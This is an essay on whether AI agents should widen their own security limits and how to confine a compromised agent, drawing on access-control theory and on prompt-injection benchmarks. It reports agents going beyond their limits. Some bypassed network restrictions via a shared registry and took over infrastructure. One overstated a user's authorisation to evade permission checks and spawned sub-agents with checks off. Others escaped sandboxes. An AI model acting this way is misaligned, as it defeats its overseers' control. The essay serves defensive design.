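# Whether an AI agent should be allowed to change its own security boundaries, and how to design them for a compromised agent

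## What an agent's security boundary is, and what it means to change it

An AI agent is a language model together with software that gives it tools to edit files, run commands, use stored credentials and send requests over a network. Companies that deploy agents therefore limit them with rules about which actions are allowed, isolated environments for the programs an agent starts, and requirements that a person approve certain actions. These limits sometimes block legitimate work, and the agent can often remove them because they consist largely of files and code, which it can edit. Whether it should be allowed to do so depends first on what the limits are made of and who may change them.

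### From model output to action

An agent's model acts on a computer only through the software around it, known as the harness. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how this works in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The harness assembles a prompt from the user's request, standing instructions and a list of available tools, and sends it to the model. The model returns either a final answer or a request for a tool call, such as listing the files in a folder. If it requests a tool call, the harness runs it, adds the output to the prompt and queries the model again. This can go on for hundreds of calls before the model returns a final answer.

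A model's text can affect a computer only through a program that could block the action. Anthropic, which makes the coding agent Claude Code, lists permission checks among the harness's jobs, along with file access and running commands. Anthropic writes in its documentation that permission rules are "enforced by Claude Code, not by the model". An instruction in the prompt to stay away from a certain folder is not part of the boundary, because it affects what the model attempts but not what the harness allows.

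### Policy, monitor and trusted computing base

A security boundary is the line between what an agent can affect and what it cannot, together with the rules and mechanisms that enforce it. The explicit rules are called the policy. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper by researchers at Google, NVIDIA and several universities, draws the line at the interfaces through which a model's requests reach protected resources (files, commands, the network and persistent state). A reference monitor checks every protected action against the policy before it happens. The trusted computing base is everything that must work correctly for the boundary to hold, including the operating system, the isolation mechanisms, the monitor and the policy itself. The paper excludes the model from this base and does not assume it will behave well. It treats the model as a potential attacker,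 so the base must withstand whatever the model sends it, much as an operating system must withstand a hostile program.

The monitor is an old idea. Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, was writing for the US Air Force, which wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer. The worry was a legitimate user who could write and run programs, and who might write one that switched off the controls. A coding agent is in much the same position: it has a valid reason to be on the machine, and it writes programs. Anderson's remedy was to check every reference by any program to any other program, file or device against a list of authorised references. The mechanism that does the checking had to satisfy three demands:

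1. It must be tamper-proof. If a program can alter the mechanism, its verdicts are worth nothing.
2. It must always be invoked, a requirement now known as complete mediation. Any program exempt from the check becomes part of the security apparatus and has to be tamper-proof and verifiable in its own right.
3. It must be small enough for analysis and tests "the completeness of which can be assured". Without that, nobody can know that the checking works in every case.

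Systems tend to satisfy one of these demands at the expense of another. Anderson's example was GCOS III, an operating system of the time. The hardware confined each user's program to its own area of memory, but most of the operating system ran with that check suspended, including when it read or wrote data on a user's behalf. If the operating system counts as the monitor, then the monitor ran to between 200,000 and 300,000 instructions, far too many to verify. Agent harnesses have a similar difficulty. Bolin notes that, as of January 2026, the Codex sandbox covered only Codex's own shell tool, and tools from outside servers had to enforce their own limits. By Anderson's second demand, each of those tools belongs to the trusted computing base, whether or not anyone has examined it.

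A sandbox limits which files, programs and network addresses a process can reach, while an approval rule determines when an agent must ask before acting. *Permissions and sandboxing*, a lecture from the University of Texas at Austin, makes this distinction, and OpenAI's *Running Codex safely* divides Codex's controls the same way. A harness rule that forbids a certain command checks the request, but it can't control what a different, permitted command does once it is running. A sandbox that the operating system enforces restricts a running command and every process it starts.

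The classical rule for how much a policy should permit is the principle of least privilege, which says that every program and every user should have only the privileges necessary for the job. Saltzer and Schroeder (1975), in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, justified it mainly as a way to limit the damage from accidents. *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (Ji, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses the principle to define privilege escalation for agents. An agent escalates its privileges whenever it makes a tool call or sends a message outside the smallest set of calls and messages that fulfils the user's request.

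The definition is exact but hard to apply because, as Ji and colleagues acknowledge, T is often unknown in advance. A phone app does a fixed set of things, so its developer can list the permissions it needs. An agent gets its task in a few plain-language sentences and discovers what the task requires as it works. Its policy will eventually forbid something the task needs if it is tight, or permit something unnecessary if it is loose. Much of the pressure to change boundaries during a task comes from this problem, which arises even without an attacker.

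### Who may change the rules

Saltzer and Schroeder ask whether a user named O'Hara could get access to file X. To answer, one must check whether O'Hara is on the file's list of authorised users, whether O'Hara may change that list, whether O'Hara may change who may change it, and so on upwards. Checking only the list can give a badly wrong answer, because a user who isn't on it may be able to add themselves.

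Computer security has two standard regimes for who can change permissions. Under discretionary access control, the holder of an object can change its permissions, roughly as with ordinary files on a personal computer. According to NIST's *discretionary access control (DAC)*, a glossary entry from the US standards institute, a subject with access to information may do one or more of several things, including passing it on, granting its own privileges to others and changing the access rules. Under mandatory access control, a central authority sets the rules, so someone who holds a top-secret document cannot relabel it as secret. According to NIST's *mandatory access control (MAC)*, a subject can have any of those powers only if the organisation has explicitly designated it as trusted.

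Saltzer and Schroeder's main reason for mandatory control was borrowed programs, rather than disloyal staff. A borrowed program comes from an outside supplier, needs access to a user's data to do its job, and has not been fully audited by anyone at the user's site. Under discretionary control, a program running on a user's behalf can do whatever that user can do, including give other people access. Their remedy was confinement, which lets the program work on the data but not authorise anyone else to see it. The same argument applies to agents with little change. A language model is a borrowed program that nobody yet knows how to audit completely, and an agent started from a developer's account can do anything the developer can, including edit the developer's security settings, unless something else confines it.

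Ji and colleagues favor mandatory access control. Their system, SEAgent, attaches security labels to agents, tools and databases and enforces fixed rules on the flows between them. It stopped every attack in the benchmarks they ran. But they assumed that an agent oversteps only when hostile input prompts it to, so we can learn little from the result about an agent that is mistaken or has the wrong goal.

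The two regimes can coexist. In one of Saltzer and Schroeder's examples, a manager lets employees set permissions on their own files as they please, provided that nobody outside the department ever gets access. For an agent, the corresponding limit is a ceiling, set by someone else, on what it can ever do under a grant. The question is which regime should govern agents or, if both should, what each should cover.

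### A build that stops at the filter

Suppose a company asks a coding agent to repair a failed build, the automated process that turns source code into a working program. A package is missing, so the agent tries to download it from a package registry, a server that distributes such components. The download fails because all of the agent's network traffic passes through a filter that allows only listed destinations, and the registry isn't on the list. While looking for the cause, the agent reads the filter's source code and finds a real bug in how it compares host names with the list.

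This situation is ordinary. OpenAI turns network access off by default in the sandbox for Codex on a user's own machine, and the Texas lecture warns students that installs fail until they enable network access. The agent has discovered two separate problems. Whether the registry belongs on the list is a policy question, while the bug is a fault in enforcement. Fixing the bug might allow traffic that the filter now blocks, or block traffic that it now allows.

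What the agent can do next depends on where the list is stored. Suppose it is in a configuration file in the project folder, where the agent has write access. The agent adds the registry with a routine one-line edit, reruns the build and reports success, and no check fails. By the O'Hara test, the agent had access to the registry and every other address all along, so the filter only guarded against accidents.

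Makers of coding agents address this problem by protecting certain paths. OpenAI's Codex keeps some paths read-only even inside folders where the agent may write. Anthropic's Claude Code does not automatically approve writes to protected paths in most modes. One mode skips nearly all prompts, including those for writes to the folder that holds a project's Claude Code settings. Anthropic recommends this mode only in isolated environments, and administrators can disable it.

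The list can instead be kept where the agent cannot edit it. Claude Code supports this through managed settings, which an organisation's IT staff deliver centrally and which user and project files cannot override. *Permission Denied* (Davidovich, Amar and colleagues, 2026) describes a strict version built for testing coding agents. Traffic runs through a proxy that the agent cannot reconfigure, most of the filesystem is read-only, and every process the agent starts inherits the limits. The agent is not told that a policy exists, so each block appears to it as an ordinary runtime failure, which in the build example would look much like a broken connection. It can retry, look for a permitted route to the same result, give up, or tell someone.

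Stricter limits can reduce how many tasks an agent completes. Davidovich and colleagues found that 7 of their 89 tasks had no solution that complied with the strictest policy. Each of the twelve combinations of model and harness also had a success rate 7.1 to 18.3 percentage points lower under that policy than with no restrictions. The policy tightened network, file and privilege limits together, so the figures don't show how much of the drop came from the network filter.

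### Five kinds of change

People who disagree about whether an agent may modify its own boundary may mean quite different acts. The build example includes at least five such acts.

1. *Asking for a change.* The agent reports that the filter blocks the registry and requests access. The boundary stays as it was until someone else decides.
2. *Narrowing the policy.* The agent notices that the list includes a server the build no longer uses, and strikes it off. Every action that the new policy permits, the old one permitted too.
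3. *Widening the policy.* The agent adds the registry. The new policy permits at least one action that the old one forbade, and this remains a widening even if the registry is harmless and the entry expires in an hour.
4. *Rewriting the enforcement code.* The agent fixes the bug in the filter. The list stays the same to the letter, yet the set of addresses the agent can reach may grow or shrink.
5. *Changing something the boundary depends on.* The agent leaves both list and filter alone and alters something they rely on, such as the service that translates host names into network addresses.

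An agent can ask for a change to its boundary even under the strictest mandatory control. Letting it narrow the boundary also looks safe, at least for secrecy and damage, and some products make narrowing easy to distinguish from widening. In Claude Code, a matching deny rule in any settings file overrides an allow rule in any other, so an agent that can only add deny rules can only narrow its boundary. Repairing the filter is harder to classify because Anderson's first requirement rules out tampering with the monitor, and a bug fix and sabotage are both edits to the same file.

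Dependencies are the easiest part of a security boundary to overlook. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* describes a recent incident in which agents in internal training and evaluation runs at OpenAI, with some model-level safeguards off, used a shared package-registry service to communicate between sandboxes and get around network restrictions. They then compromised infrastructure at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and gained administrator access to an OpenAI research cluster. No outside attacker directed them. Direct connections were restricted, but the registry service could make outbound requests on the agents' behalf, and separate runs could write to the state it shared between them. The boundary therefore depended on the service. Saltzer and Schroeder warned in 1975 that every mechanism users share is a potential path for information between them and must be designed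 with great care.

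## Arguments for and against letting an agent change its own limits

The main argument for letting agents adjust their own limits is that the people who set those limits can't foresee everything a task will need. In the build example, whoever wrote the filter's list could not have known which package would go missing. *Architecting Secure AI Agents* (Xiang, Zagieboylo et al., 2026) argues that an agent doing open-ended work has to be able to revise both its plan and its policy along the way. The paper takes this position even though it comes from research on defence against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in content an agent reads and the agent follows them. Fixed rules are attractive in that field because hostile text can't rewrite them.

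### Work that nobody can specify in advance

Suppose a user asks an agent to fetch last week's sales from a billing service and plot the trend. The agent calls the service at the address in its plan and gets an error, because the company has moved the service to a new address. An agent bound to its original plan repeats the failing call and never finishes.

Debugging is harder still, because nobody can list at the start all the files the agent will need to read, change or run. For example, a developer might ask why a service keeps crashing, under a policy that lets the agent read the source code and run the tests. But the crash occurs only on the live system, and the evidence is in a log file that the policy doesn't cover. Until the agent has read that log, it can't tell which other files it will need.

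Xiang and colleagues raise two objections to writing contingencies into the plan, such as looking up the new address if a call fails. People can foresee only a few of the ways a program will fail, and an attacker who controls an error message could choose which branch the agent takes.

A fixed rule can also be too strict in some cases and too loose in others. Xiang and colleagues discuss a payment rule from an existing defence, which roughly lets an agent send money only to a recipient the user named. The rule blocks a request to "pay the bill in this email", because the email, not the user, names the recipient. But if a user asks the agent to pay a friend back for a bouquet and a hostile web page inflates the price, the rule doesn't protect the user, because it ignores the amount. Handling both cases would require loosening the rule on recipients and tightening it on amounts, so part of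 the case for flexible policies is a case for stricter limits.

It is less clear how often real work needs a change of policy midway. Xiang and colleagues found that only 6 of the 97 tasks in AgentDojo, a popular benchmark for prompt injection, require a new plan or policy. They consider this a flaw in the benchmark because it makes rigid defences look more useful than they are. The strictest policy that Davidovich and colleagues tested made a similar share of tasks impossible, 7 of 89. Neither figure comes from ordinary use, and hours-long debugging sessions presumably hit such limits more often.

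This shows that somebody must be able to change the policy during a task, but not that the agent should. In the crash example, the agent could report where the log file is and wait. Even the design that Xiang and colleagues recommend divides the work. One component proposes a plan and a policy, an approver accepts or rejects them and can call in a person, and an enforcer checks each action against the approved plan and policy.

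### Broad grants and tired approvers

Waiting has drawbacks too, and owners often avoid it by granting too much access at the start. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) describes a coding assistant connected to GitHub, where developers keep code in repositories. A user asks it to summarise the open bug reports and requests in one repository, which takes two read-only tools. If the user logged it in with an older type of all-purpose access token, it has about 40 tools, including 16 that can make changes, for every repository the user can access. A narrower token would be enough for this task but not for the next, fixing a broken build, which requires code changes.

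Parkinson and colleagues cite a vendor's analysis of cloud accounts, in which identities used only 1% of the permissions they held, and a study of 447,000 GitHub workflows (automated scripts), which found excess privileges in 99.8% of them. Neither figure is about agents in particular. A test of agents gives some support to the case against letting them set their own limits. Across 544 scenarios, 6 of 11 agents chose a tool with more privilege than they needed in over 30% of cases. An agent that could set its own limits might well give itself more privilege than it needs too.

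The owner can instead give the agent few permissions and approve each additional one. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts. This rate alone doesn't prove carelessness, because most prompts probably concern harmless commands. But users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code proposes, and paid testers in an Anthropic trial stopped only 13.6% of dangerous commands.

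About 62% of users have also at some point switched off permission prompts or told Claude Code not to ask again about shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions begin with permission checks bypassed. A sandbox reduces the need for prompts, but Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls sandboxing "safe but high-maintenance", because someone has to configure each new capability.

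These numbers are good evidence against asking people about everything, but weak evidence for asking the agent instead. Anthropic's remedy was auto mode, in which a classifier reviews each tool call and blocks those it judges irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's environment. Auto mode also ignores any allow rule broad enough to permit arbitrary code. Anthropic reports that the classifier blocked 89% of the dangerous commands in the trial, though the company has a commercial interest in promoting its product.

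The classifier also caught an agent inside Anthropic. A user had asked it to set up read-only access to billing, and it chose a role with full administrative control of the account. Anthropic mentions no attacker. The agent misjudged how much authority the job required, and it would have made the same mistake if it had been the only judge of its own limits.

### Holes that an agent finds first

An agent that reads its own filter's source code may find a hole its owners missed. If it can only report the hole, the hole stays open until someone reads the report, and attackers have AI too. David Sancho, a threat researcher at the security company TrendAI, argues in *The Next AI Safety Challenge Isn't Intelligence, it's Authority* (2026) that AI shortens the time between the discovery of a weakness and an attack on it, which leaves defenders less time to investigate and repair it. The technology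 news site SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that people in the security industry who had expected AI to favour defenders now expected it to favour attackers, at least for the next few years.

Speed matters most when closing security holes, though, and closing one usually narrows what an agent can do. A missing permission usually only delays the agent's work. The exception is an agent that responds to attacks and suddenly needs access to a system to contain one, but its owner can foresee that need and arrange emergency access in advance.

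An agent can also write a repair without being allowed to install it. Claude Security, an Anthropic product that scans code for vulnerabilities, suggests patches, and people decide whether to apply them. Whether agents should do more than suggest patches depends on how reliable automated repairs are.

Sancho thinks incidents in which models at OpenAI and Anthropic reached beyond their test environments point to a need for reliable constraints around the agent, and doesn't conclude that agents should manage their own limits. Sancho also thinks these incidents make authority a more pressing security question than intelligence. The SiliconANGLE article also relays a story from George Kurtz, chief executive of the security company CrowdStrike, about a firm that gave an agent the firm's security policy, which the agent promptly rewrote. The story is weak evidence because it is a vendor's anecdote.

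### Authority on loan

Parkinson and colleagues propose *elastic least privilege*, which gives an agent flexibility but not final control over its permissions. The agent starts with a small baseline of permissions. Its owner sets an envelope in advance, which is the most authority the agent can hold without a change of policy. Inside the envelope, the agent can take on more authority without asking anyone, but only on a lease that expires, and a separate credential issuer charges the price of that authority against a budget. The agent sees the prices and can return authority early to stop the charges.

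An agent can't hold certain combinations of permissions, however large its budget. In the main example, the organisation's security staff forbid an agent to combine untrusted input, sensitive data and a channel to the outside within one session. An agent with all three could read a hostile instruction, collect secrets and send them out. A permission still counts after the agent gives it back, because whatever the agent has read is still in its context.

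The price per minute depends on how powerful the permissions are and how close the session is to a forbidden combination:

price per minute = (sum of the weights of the extra permissions) × 1 / (1 − φ)

Parkinson and colleagues suggest weights of 1 for reading, 3 for writing and 9 for administering. The symbol φ stands for the fraction of the forbidden combination already present, so the multiplier is 1.5 with one of the three elements and 3 with two. Repeated requests add a further penalty that fades with time.

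In the worked example, an agent repairing a build has already read public bug reports, which count as untrusted input, so reading the code uses 1 × 1.5 = 1.5 units a minute. Write access to a public repository adds an outside channel, which raises the rate for reading and writing together to (1 + 3) × 3 = 12 units a minute. An agent that first reads to find the fault, then writes for six minutes and gives up both permissions uses 93 units, including a small surcharge. Taking both permissions for 20 minutes at the start would use 240.

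The example also includes an agent hijacked by hidden instructions in a bug report to gather the user's private code and publish it. The budget holds 600 units and refills at 5 a minute. The agent gets read access to eight private repositories before the budget is too low for a ninth. About ten minutes later, the budget runs out and the issuer withdraws access to all eight. Both attempts to publish fail because publishing would complete the forbidden combination.

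So the prices limited how much the agent could read and for how long, but a flat prohibition stopped the theft. Parkinson and colleagues acknowledge this, and add that a budget limits exposure rather than harm, since a disclosure can take seconds. Their numbers come from a short simulation with settings chosen for illustration, and it is still unknown whether agents would respond to the prices at all.

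Under the O'Hara test from Saltzer and Schroeder, an agent that can lease anything in the envelope had access to it all along, subject to price and the forbidden combinations. An owner worried about hijacking should therefore judge the envelope as if the agent already held everything in it. The scheme's advantage is that an agent working normally holds less authority for less time, which leaves less for an attacker to find in a hijacking.

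### Honest and hostile requests look alike

If events during a task can loosen a policy, anyone who can influence those events can try to loosen it. Xiang and colleagues call this a security paradox, because the updates that make an agent useful also let untrusted data shape its policy. In the build example, the agent asks to add the registry because of a message about a missing package. That message may be accurate, or an attacker may have planted it to get a malicious package installed. The agent's request to its owner could read the same either way. Human developers face this problem too, and often follow repair instructions from the internet without checking them.

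*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) finds a circularity in systems where a model turns the user's plain-language request into a policy and then works under that policy. Someone who manipulates the prompt can get extra authority from the process that is supposed to limit authority.

Xiang and colleagues respond by letting a model judge a proposed change but restricting what it can see. The model reads only a structured summary of the task so far and the proposed change, never the raw web page or error message. They criticize Progent, a system that controls agents' tool permissions, for giving unfiltered output from the environment to the model that updates its policy.

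Their remedy stops the attacker from addressing the judge directly. It may also remove evidence the judge needs, because a summary such as "add this registry" doesn't show whether the registry is trustworthy. Xiang and colleagues concede that using a learned judge rules out a complete formal guarantee. They aim to make low-effort attacks unlikely to succeed and to make other attacks require substantial resources.

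### Evidence from an interested party

An owner might instead give an agent little freedom at first and more as it performs well, much as companies treat new employees. In *Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?*, Zhang and Zhang (2026) call this earned autonomy. They accept it as a way to share out authority beneath a fixed ceiling, but they object to letting performance raise the ceiling.

One reason is that the record of completed tasks, passed tests and low error rates often comes from the sessions of the same agent that would gain from the promotion. An agent that writes the tests, runs them and reports the results partly controls its own privileges.

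An accurate record of ordinary tasks shows that an agent can use its authority effectively. But those tasks contain few attacks, so the record is little evidence of how the agent would respond to one, which matters most for security. For example, a coding agent could repair a thousand builds correctly and still follow the instructions in the first hostile error message it reads.

An agent may bypass its limits even if it has no goals of its own. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its models Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes rare cases in which Mythos 5.1 worked around safety classifiers or broken permission checks, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorised. In very rare cases it launched further agents with the checks disabled. Anthropic found that in these cases the model was trying to finish the user's task and was not pursuing a goal of its own.

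They made up less than 0.01% of the completions that Anthropic monitored. That rate is low for any single task, but a company whose agents produced a million completions could still see up to a hundred cases. The model also accepts unverifiable claims of authorisation somewhat more readily than Claude Opus 5, which is a bad trait in anything that decides who gets more permission.

Better evidence can answer part of the objection. Zhang and Zhang suggest evidence that the agent can't produce with its existing authority, such as a result from an independently controlled evaluator or a fresh signature from a person. An evaluator can test the agent against attacks, but the result would still be a failure rate, and even a low rate matters if the agent faces enough attacks.

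### One wrong action and one wrong widening

When a hijacked agent widens its own policy, the damage includes everything the new policy later allows, whereas the damage from an email it shouldn't have sent is limited to the effects of that email. Surapani and colleagues make this point about agents that install their own tools, where an injected instruction to install a tool widens the boundary for every later action in the session.

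Suppose that each time an agent reads content designed to trick it into wrongly widening its own limits, the attack succeeds with probability p. If the attacks are independent, the agent resists all n of them with probability (1 − p)^n, so the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)^n. With p at 1%, that chance passes 50% at the 69th attack and reaches about 63% at the 100th.

The assumed 1% can be compared with measured rates. Anthropic commissioned the testing company Trajectory Labs to run 72 prompt-injection scenarios ten times each on models available in July 2026. The attacks succeeded 5.83% of the time against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with Codex's automatic reviewer switched on. Against Anthropic's latest models with permission checks bypassed, they succeeded 0.09% of the time on average.

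| Chance of failure per exposure | After 10 exposures | After 100 | After 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.09% | 0.9% | 8.6% | 59% |
| 1% | 9.6% | 63% | over 99.9% |
| 5.83% | 45% | 99.8% | over 99.9% |

With auto mode on, none of the 720 attempts succeeded against three Anthropic models. That is a good result, but the true success rate may still be above zero. If it were 0.4%, 720 independent attempts would all fail about one time in eighteen, and an agent exposed to 100 attacks would lose its boundary about a third of the time. The attacks had also been optimised against an older Anthropic model, whereas a determined attacker would target the one in use. And they aimed at harms such as data theft and fraud, so the rate at which agents wrongly widen their boundaries could be higher or lower.

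The weakest assumption in the calculation is that attempts are independent. If an agent either always falls for a particular trick or never does, repeating the trick doesn't raise the chance of success, so a 1% chance is still 1% after 100 tries. Real attempts seem to be partly independent. The technology news site VentureBeat reported Anthropic's figures for an older model, Claude Opus 4.6, working through a graphical interface without safeguards. A single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and the chance of at least one success reached 78.6% by the 200th attempt. If the attempts had been independent, that chance would have passed 99% by the 24th.

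Correlation therefore makes a single agent safer under repeated attack than the formula implies. It also makes failures cluster. A trick that works on one copy of a model will probably work on the others, so a company that runs a hundred copies could lose many boundaries on the same day.

The best reply to the argument from irreversibility is that an owner can often restore a boundary the agent has widened. In the 1% case, if each mistake affected only the exposure where it happened, the owner would expect one bad action in 100 exposures. If nothing restores a lost boundary, the agent meets about 37 of the 100, on average, with its boundary already gone. Resetting the policy after every ten exposures, for instance by starting each session from a clean copy, cuts that number to about 4.

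A reset doesn't change the 63% chance of at least one loss, and it can't recover a secret that has already leaked. It also needs a clean copy that the agent can't reach. Fei, Fei and colleagues (2026) found in *When Answering Is Administering* that a single accepted policy change can alter every later check and persist into later sessions, so they judge safety over a whole run.

### Who decides on a widening

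Almost none of these objections apply when an agent narrows its own limits. *ActPlane* (2026) describes a system in which agents can add rules for themselves and the programs they start, but can't remove or weaken rules they inherited. The operating system enforces these rules. Advocates and sceptics of flexible policies could both accept this arrangement for the bouquet payment. It doesn't help the agent that needs the log file, and they disagree about cases like that one.

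The two sides are closer than they seem. Parkinson and colleagues let an agent widen its active permissions unattended, but only inside an envelope that its owner has approved. Zhang and Zhang would let the outer limit change only through a new grant from the user. Xiang and colleagues trust a model with the decision the most, because they think fixed rules are often not enough to determine whether a new address serves the user's task. They still want a separate approver with restricted input, and a person to decide ambiguous cases. The main disagreement is whether a model may approve wider permissions that no person has consented to, either in advance or at the time.

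Earned-autonomy frameworks, which expand an agent's autonomy after good performance, offer the closest thing to a defence of widening its limits without review. Zhang and Zhang cite guidance from Amazon Web Services and the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, among other examples. Such a framework allows unreviewed widening only if each promotion is automatic and no fixed limit caps the highest level. Its defenders can fairly argue that a long record is better evidence than a first-day guess, and that owners who never extend trust will eventually switch the controls off, as many Claude Code users already do.

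Letting an agent widen its own limits without review is easiest to defend in an isolated environment that holds nothing valuable and that the owner can throw away. The agent could rewrite every rule it finds there, because the environment's outer boundary protects the owner and the agent can't change that boundary. Surapani and colleagues leave open whether agents should be able to extend themselves anywhere else.

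## Planning for a compromised agent

An agent that can't change its own security policy can still do damage with the permissions it already has. Nobody can reliably predict how badly an agent will behave, so the cautious approach is to assume that it is already compromised, meaning its actions may not serve its user, and to build limits that work even then.

### From breached networks to untrusted models

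Companies once defended their networks mainly at the edge. A firewall inspected traffic from outside, while machines inside largely trusted one another, so an intruder with one stolen password could move from machine to machine. Defenders who "assume breach" plan as if that intruder were already inside. Zero-trust security, a term the analyst John Kindervag popularised around 2010, applies this assumption to access control. The system checks who is making each request and whether they may use that particular resource, even when the request comes from inside the network.

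AWS's *Design principles*, guidance from Amazon's cloud business, recommends giving each agent its own identity, only the privileges its job requires, and credentials limited to one session. It also recommends validating messages between agents the same way as input from strangers.

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* leaves the model out of the trusted computing base and asks for a security argument that holds even if the model has the wrong goals, cheats on its training tests or carries a hidden backdoor. For example, a build agent can't publish private code if its only route out is a filter that rejects uploads and that the agent can't alter. This is an argument about the system, and an engineer can check it. The requirement excludes the common argument that the agent won't publish the code because it would recognise the request as malicious, which is a prediction about the model.

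*Building secure AI agents*, a short guide from the web-hosting company Vercel, suggests testing each capability by assuming the model does exactly what an attacker writes. If the result would be unacceptable, the model shouldn't have that capability.

### One limit for several causes

Suppose the build agent is about to upload private source code to a public website. It may have followed a hidden instruction in an error message, mistaken a public repository for a private one, or found an outside service that could help it pass the tests and ignored what its user would want. The network filter receives the same request in each case, so a filter that rejects uploads to that site blocks it regardless of the cause.

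*KAIROS* (Hempel, Loose and colleagues, 2026) claims that its monitor confines an agent whether the trouble comes from an injection, a misaligned model, a poisoned tool or a plain mistake. An agent that makes a mistake isn't looking for gaps in its limits, so even a crude rule will catch many of its errors, but a capable agent with the wrong goal can search for gaps for hours. A limit built for the second agent also covers the first, so it makes sense to design for the worst case rather than the most common one.

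The other two causes are worth planning for even where injection is unlikely. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes tests in realistic workplace applications, which OpenAI made difficult with ambiguous instructions, similar-looking resources and complicated permissions. Every task could be completed safely, but GPT-5.6 Sol produced a misaligned outcome, such as an unauthorised purchase or a data leak, in 18.8% of cases, and GPT-6 Astra did so in 3.4%. The rates fell to 8.0% and 3.0% when OpenAI also gave the models a policy on when to ask for confirmation. The UK AI Security Institute's *Incident Report* describes unsanctioned actions by agents on the live internet in 10 of 122 runs of a hacking test. The institute had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the developers' misuse filters for this test.

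### How much to distrust

"Compromised" can mean several things, and each stronger assumption leaves the owner with less to rely on.

The mildest assumption is that an attacker controls some of the text the agent reads. The owner can still trust the harness, the sandbox and the user's instructions, and can partly trust the model's judgement. Training the model against prompt injection and scanning incoming text with detectors both help in this case. Any agent that reads web pages, emails or other people's code needs these defences, and they require little from the owner because vendors build them in.

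The next case to plan for is an attacker who controls every tool call. The harness, its permission rules and the tools still work, but the agent's stated reasons and its summary of what the user wanted can't be trusted. The rules therefore have to make sense without them. Such rules will block some legitimate work, but they are worth having once an agent holds credentials, can send or delete things, or works unsupervised.

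If an agent has a shell, an attacker who compromises it can write and run programs inside the sandbox. Checks on tool calls are then no longer enough, because a script can do things that don't appear in any tool call. The owner can trust the operating system that enforces the sandbox and whatever lies outside the sandbox, but not any file, password or check inside it. Operating-system sandboxes add little overhead and come with some of the main coding agents, so there is little reason to let an agent run commands without one.

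The attacker may also control the sandbox's operating system. Many sandboxes share a kernel, the core of the operating system, with the host machine, so a flaw in that kernel endangers the host. A virtual machine has its own kernel. If the agent takes over that kernel, the owner still controls the hypervisor (the software that runs virtual machines), the host and any monitor placed there.

Ordinary companies once had little reason to worry that an agent would break out of its sandbox, but recent models have shown that they can. Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that in expert-led tests GPT-6 Astra escaped a hardened browser's sandbox, ran commands on the host and found several flaws in a hardened operating system. Anthropic reports that an outside tester saw Claude Mythos 5.1 exploit a sandbox flaw to read files outside its environment,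 an incident the company rates as low in severity. Running the agent in a virtual machine isolates it further and adds little delay. In Kairos, which uses a small virtual machine, mediation adds about 1.9 milliseconds to each file operation and 1.2 to each network request, far less than a model takes to respond. A virtual machine is a sensible default for an agent that runs unattended, handles hostile code or uses a model that is good at hacking.

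Finally, the host may be compromised too. Every monitor, log and stored credential on that machine is then suspect, and the owner can rely only on protections outside it, such as a network filter on separate hardware, a credential service that can stop issuing credentials, or backups the host can't overwrite. Hardware can verify that a machine starts the correct operating system, which detects a replaced system but not an attack that exploits a flaw after start-up. Kairos doesn't cover this case, because Hempel and colleagues trust the host and leave escapes from the virtual machine out of their threat model.

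Planning for a hostile host means running more machines, ideally with different people administering them. Laboratories that test models' hacking skills should pay for this, and so should services where one compromised host would expose many customers. Other companies can do just the cheap part, which is keeping production keys and their only backups off the machines that run agents.

### How often injections get through

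The latest models resist most known attacks. Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems, maintains a benchmark of injections drawn from its public competitions. Anthropic reports that attackers succeeded 0.1% of the time with one attempt against Claude Fable 5.1 and 1.0% of the time with 15. On a nearly identical set, OpenAI reports 8.5% after 15 attempts for GPT-6 Astra, down from 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The two companies' models ran with different safeguards, so their results aren't directly comparable.

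OpenAI also tests its models with its own automated attacker. Resistance to injections in third-party content rose from 96.23% with GPT-5.6 Sol to 99.79% with GPT-6 Astra, which means the failure rate fell about eighteen-fold. But OpenAI used a similar automated attacker to train the model, so an unfamiliar one may succeed more often.

An attacker who adapts succeeds much more often. Gray Swan's tool Shade trains an attacking agent on 40 coding scenarios and then gives it 200 attempts at each. Anthropic reports that a new, stronger version of Shade succeeded in 56.87% of attempts against Fable 5.1, and at least once in 38 of the 40 scenarios. Detectors that inspect tool results before the model acts on them cut the success rate to 12.80% of attempts, but the attacker still succeeded at least once in 36 scenarios.

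Anthropic calls this test highly permissive, which is partly fair. The attacker practised on the same scenarios it was tested on, which real attackers usually can't do, and 200 attempts would give a defender many chances to notice. But an attacker targeting a popular open-source project could come close to those conditions by rebuilding the project on their own computer and practising on a copy of the agent.

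All the successful attacks on Fable 5.1 in that test went through an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic's product can pass a request to Opus 4.8 when a classifier flags it as related to hacking. This happened to about 64% of requests, so someone who chose the product for the strength of its newest model would mostly have been relying on the older one. None of the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself led to a successful attack.

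Attack success rates also depend on where the agent works. VentureBeat reported that Claude Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 attempts in a constrained coding environment, while in a graphical interface an attacker with 200 attempts got through 57.1% of the time even with safeguards on. Fable 5.1 was instead weaker in coding, and Shade succeeded in only 0.07% of attempts against it in graphical interfaces. Anthropic has since released a successor, described in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), whose weak spot may be different. An owner who sets limits to suit one model's test results would have to revise them every few months.

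### If models become robust enough

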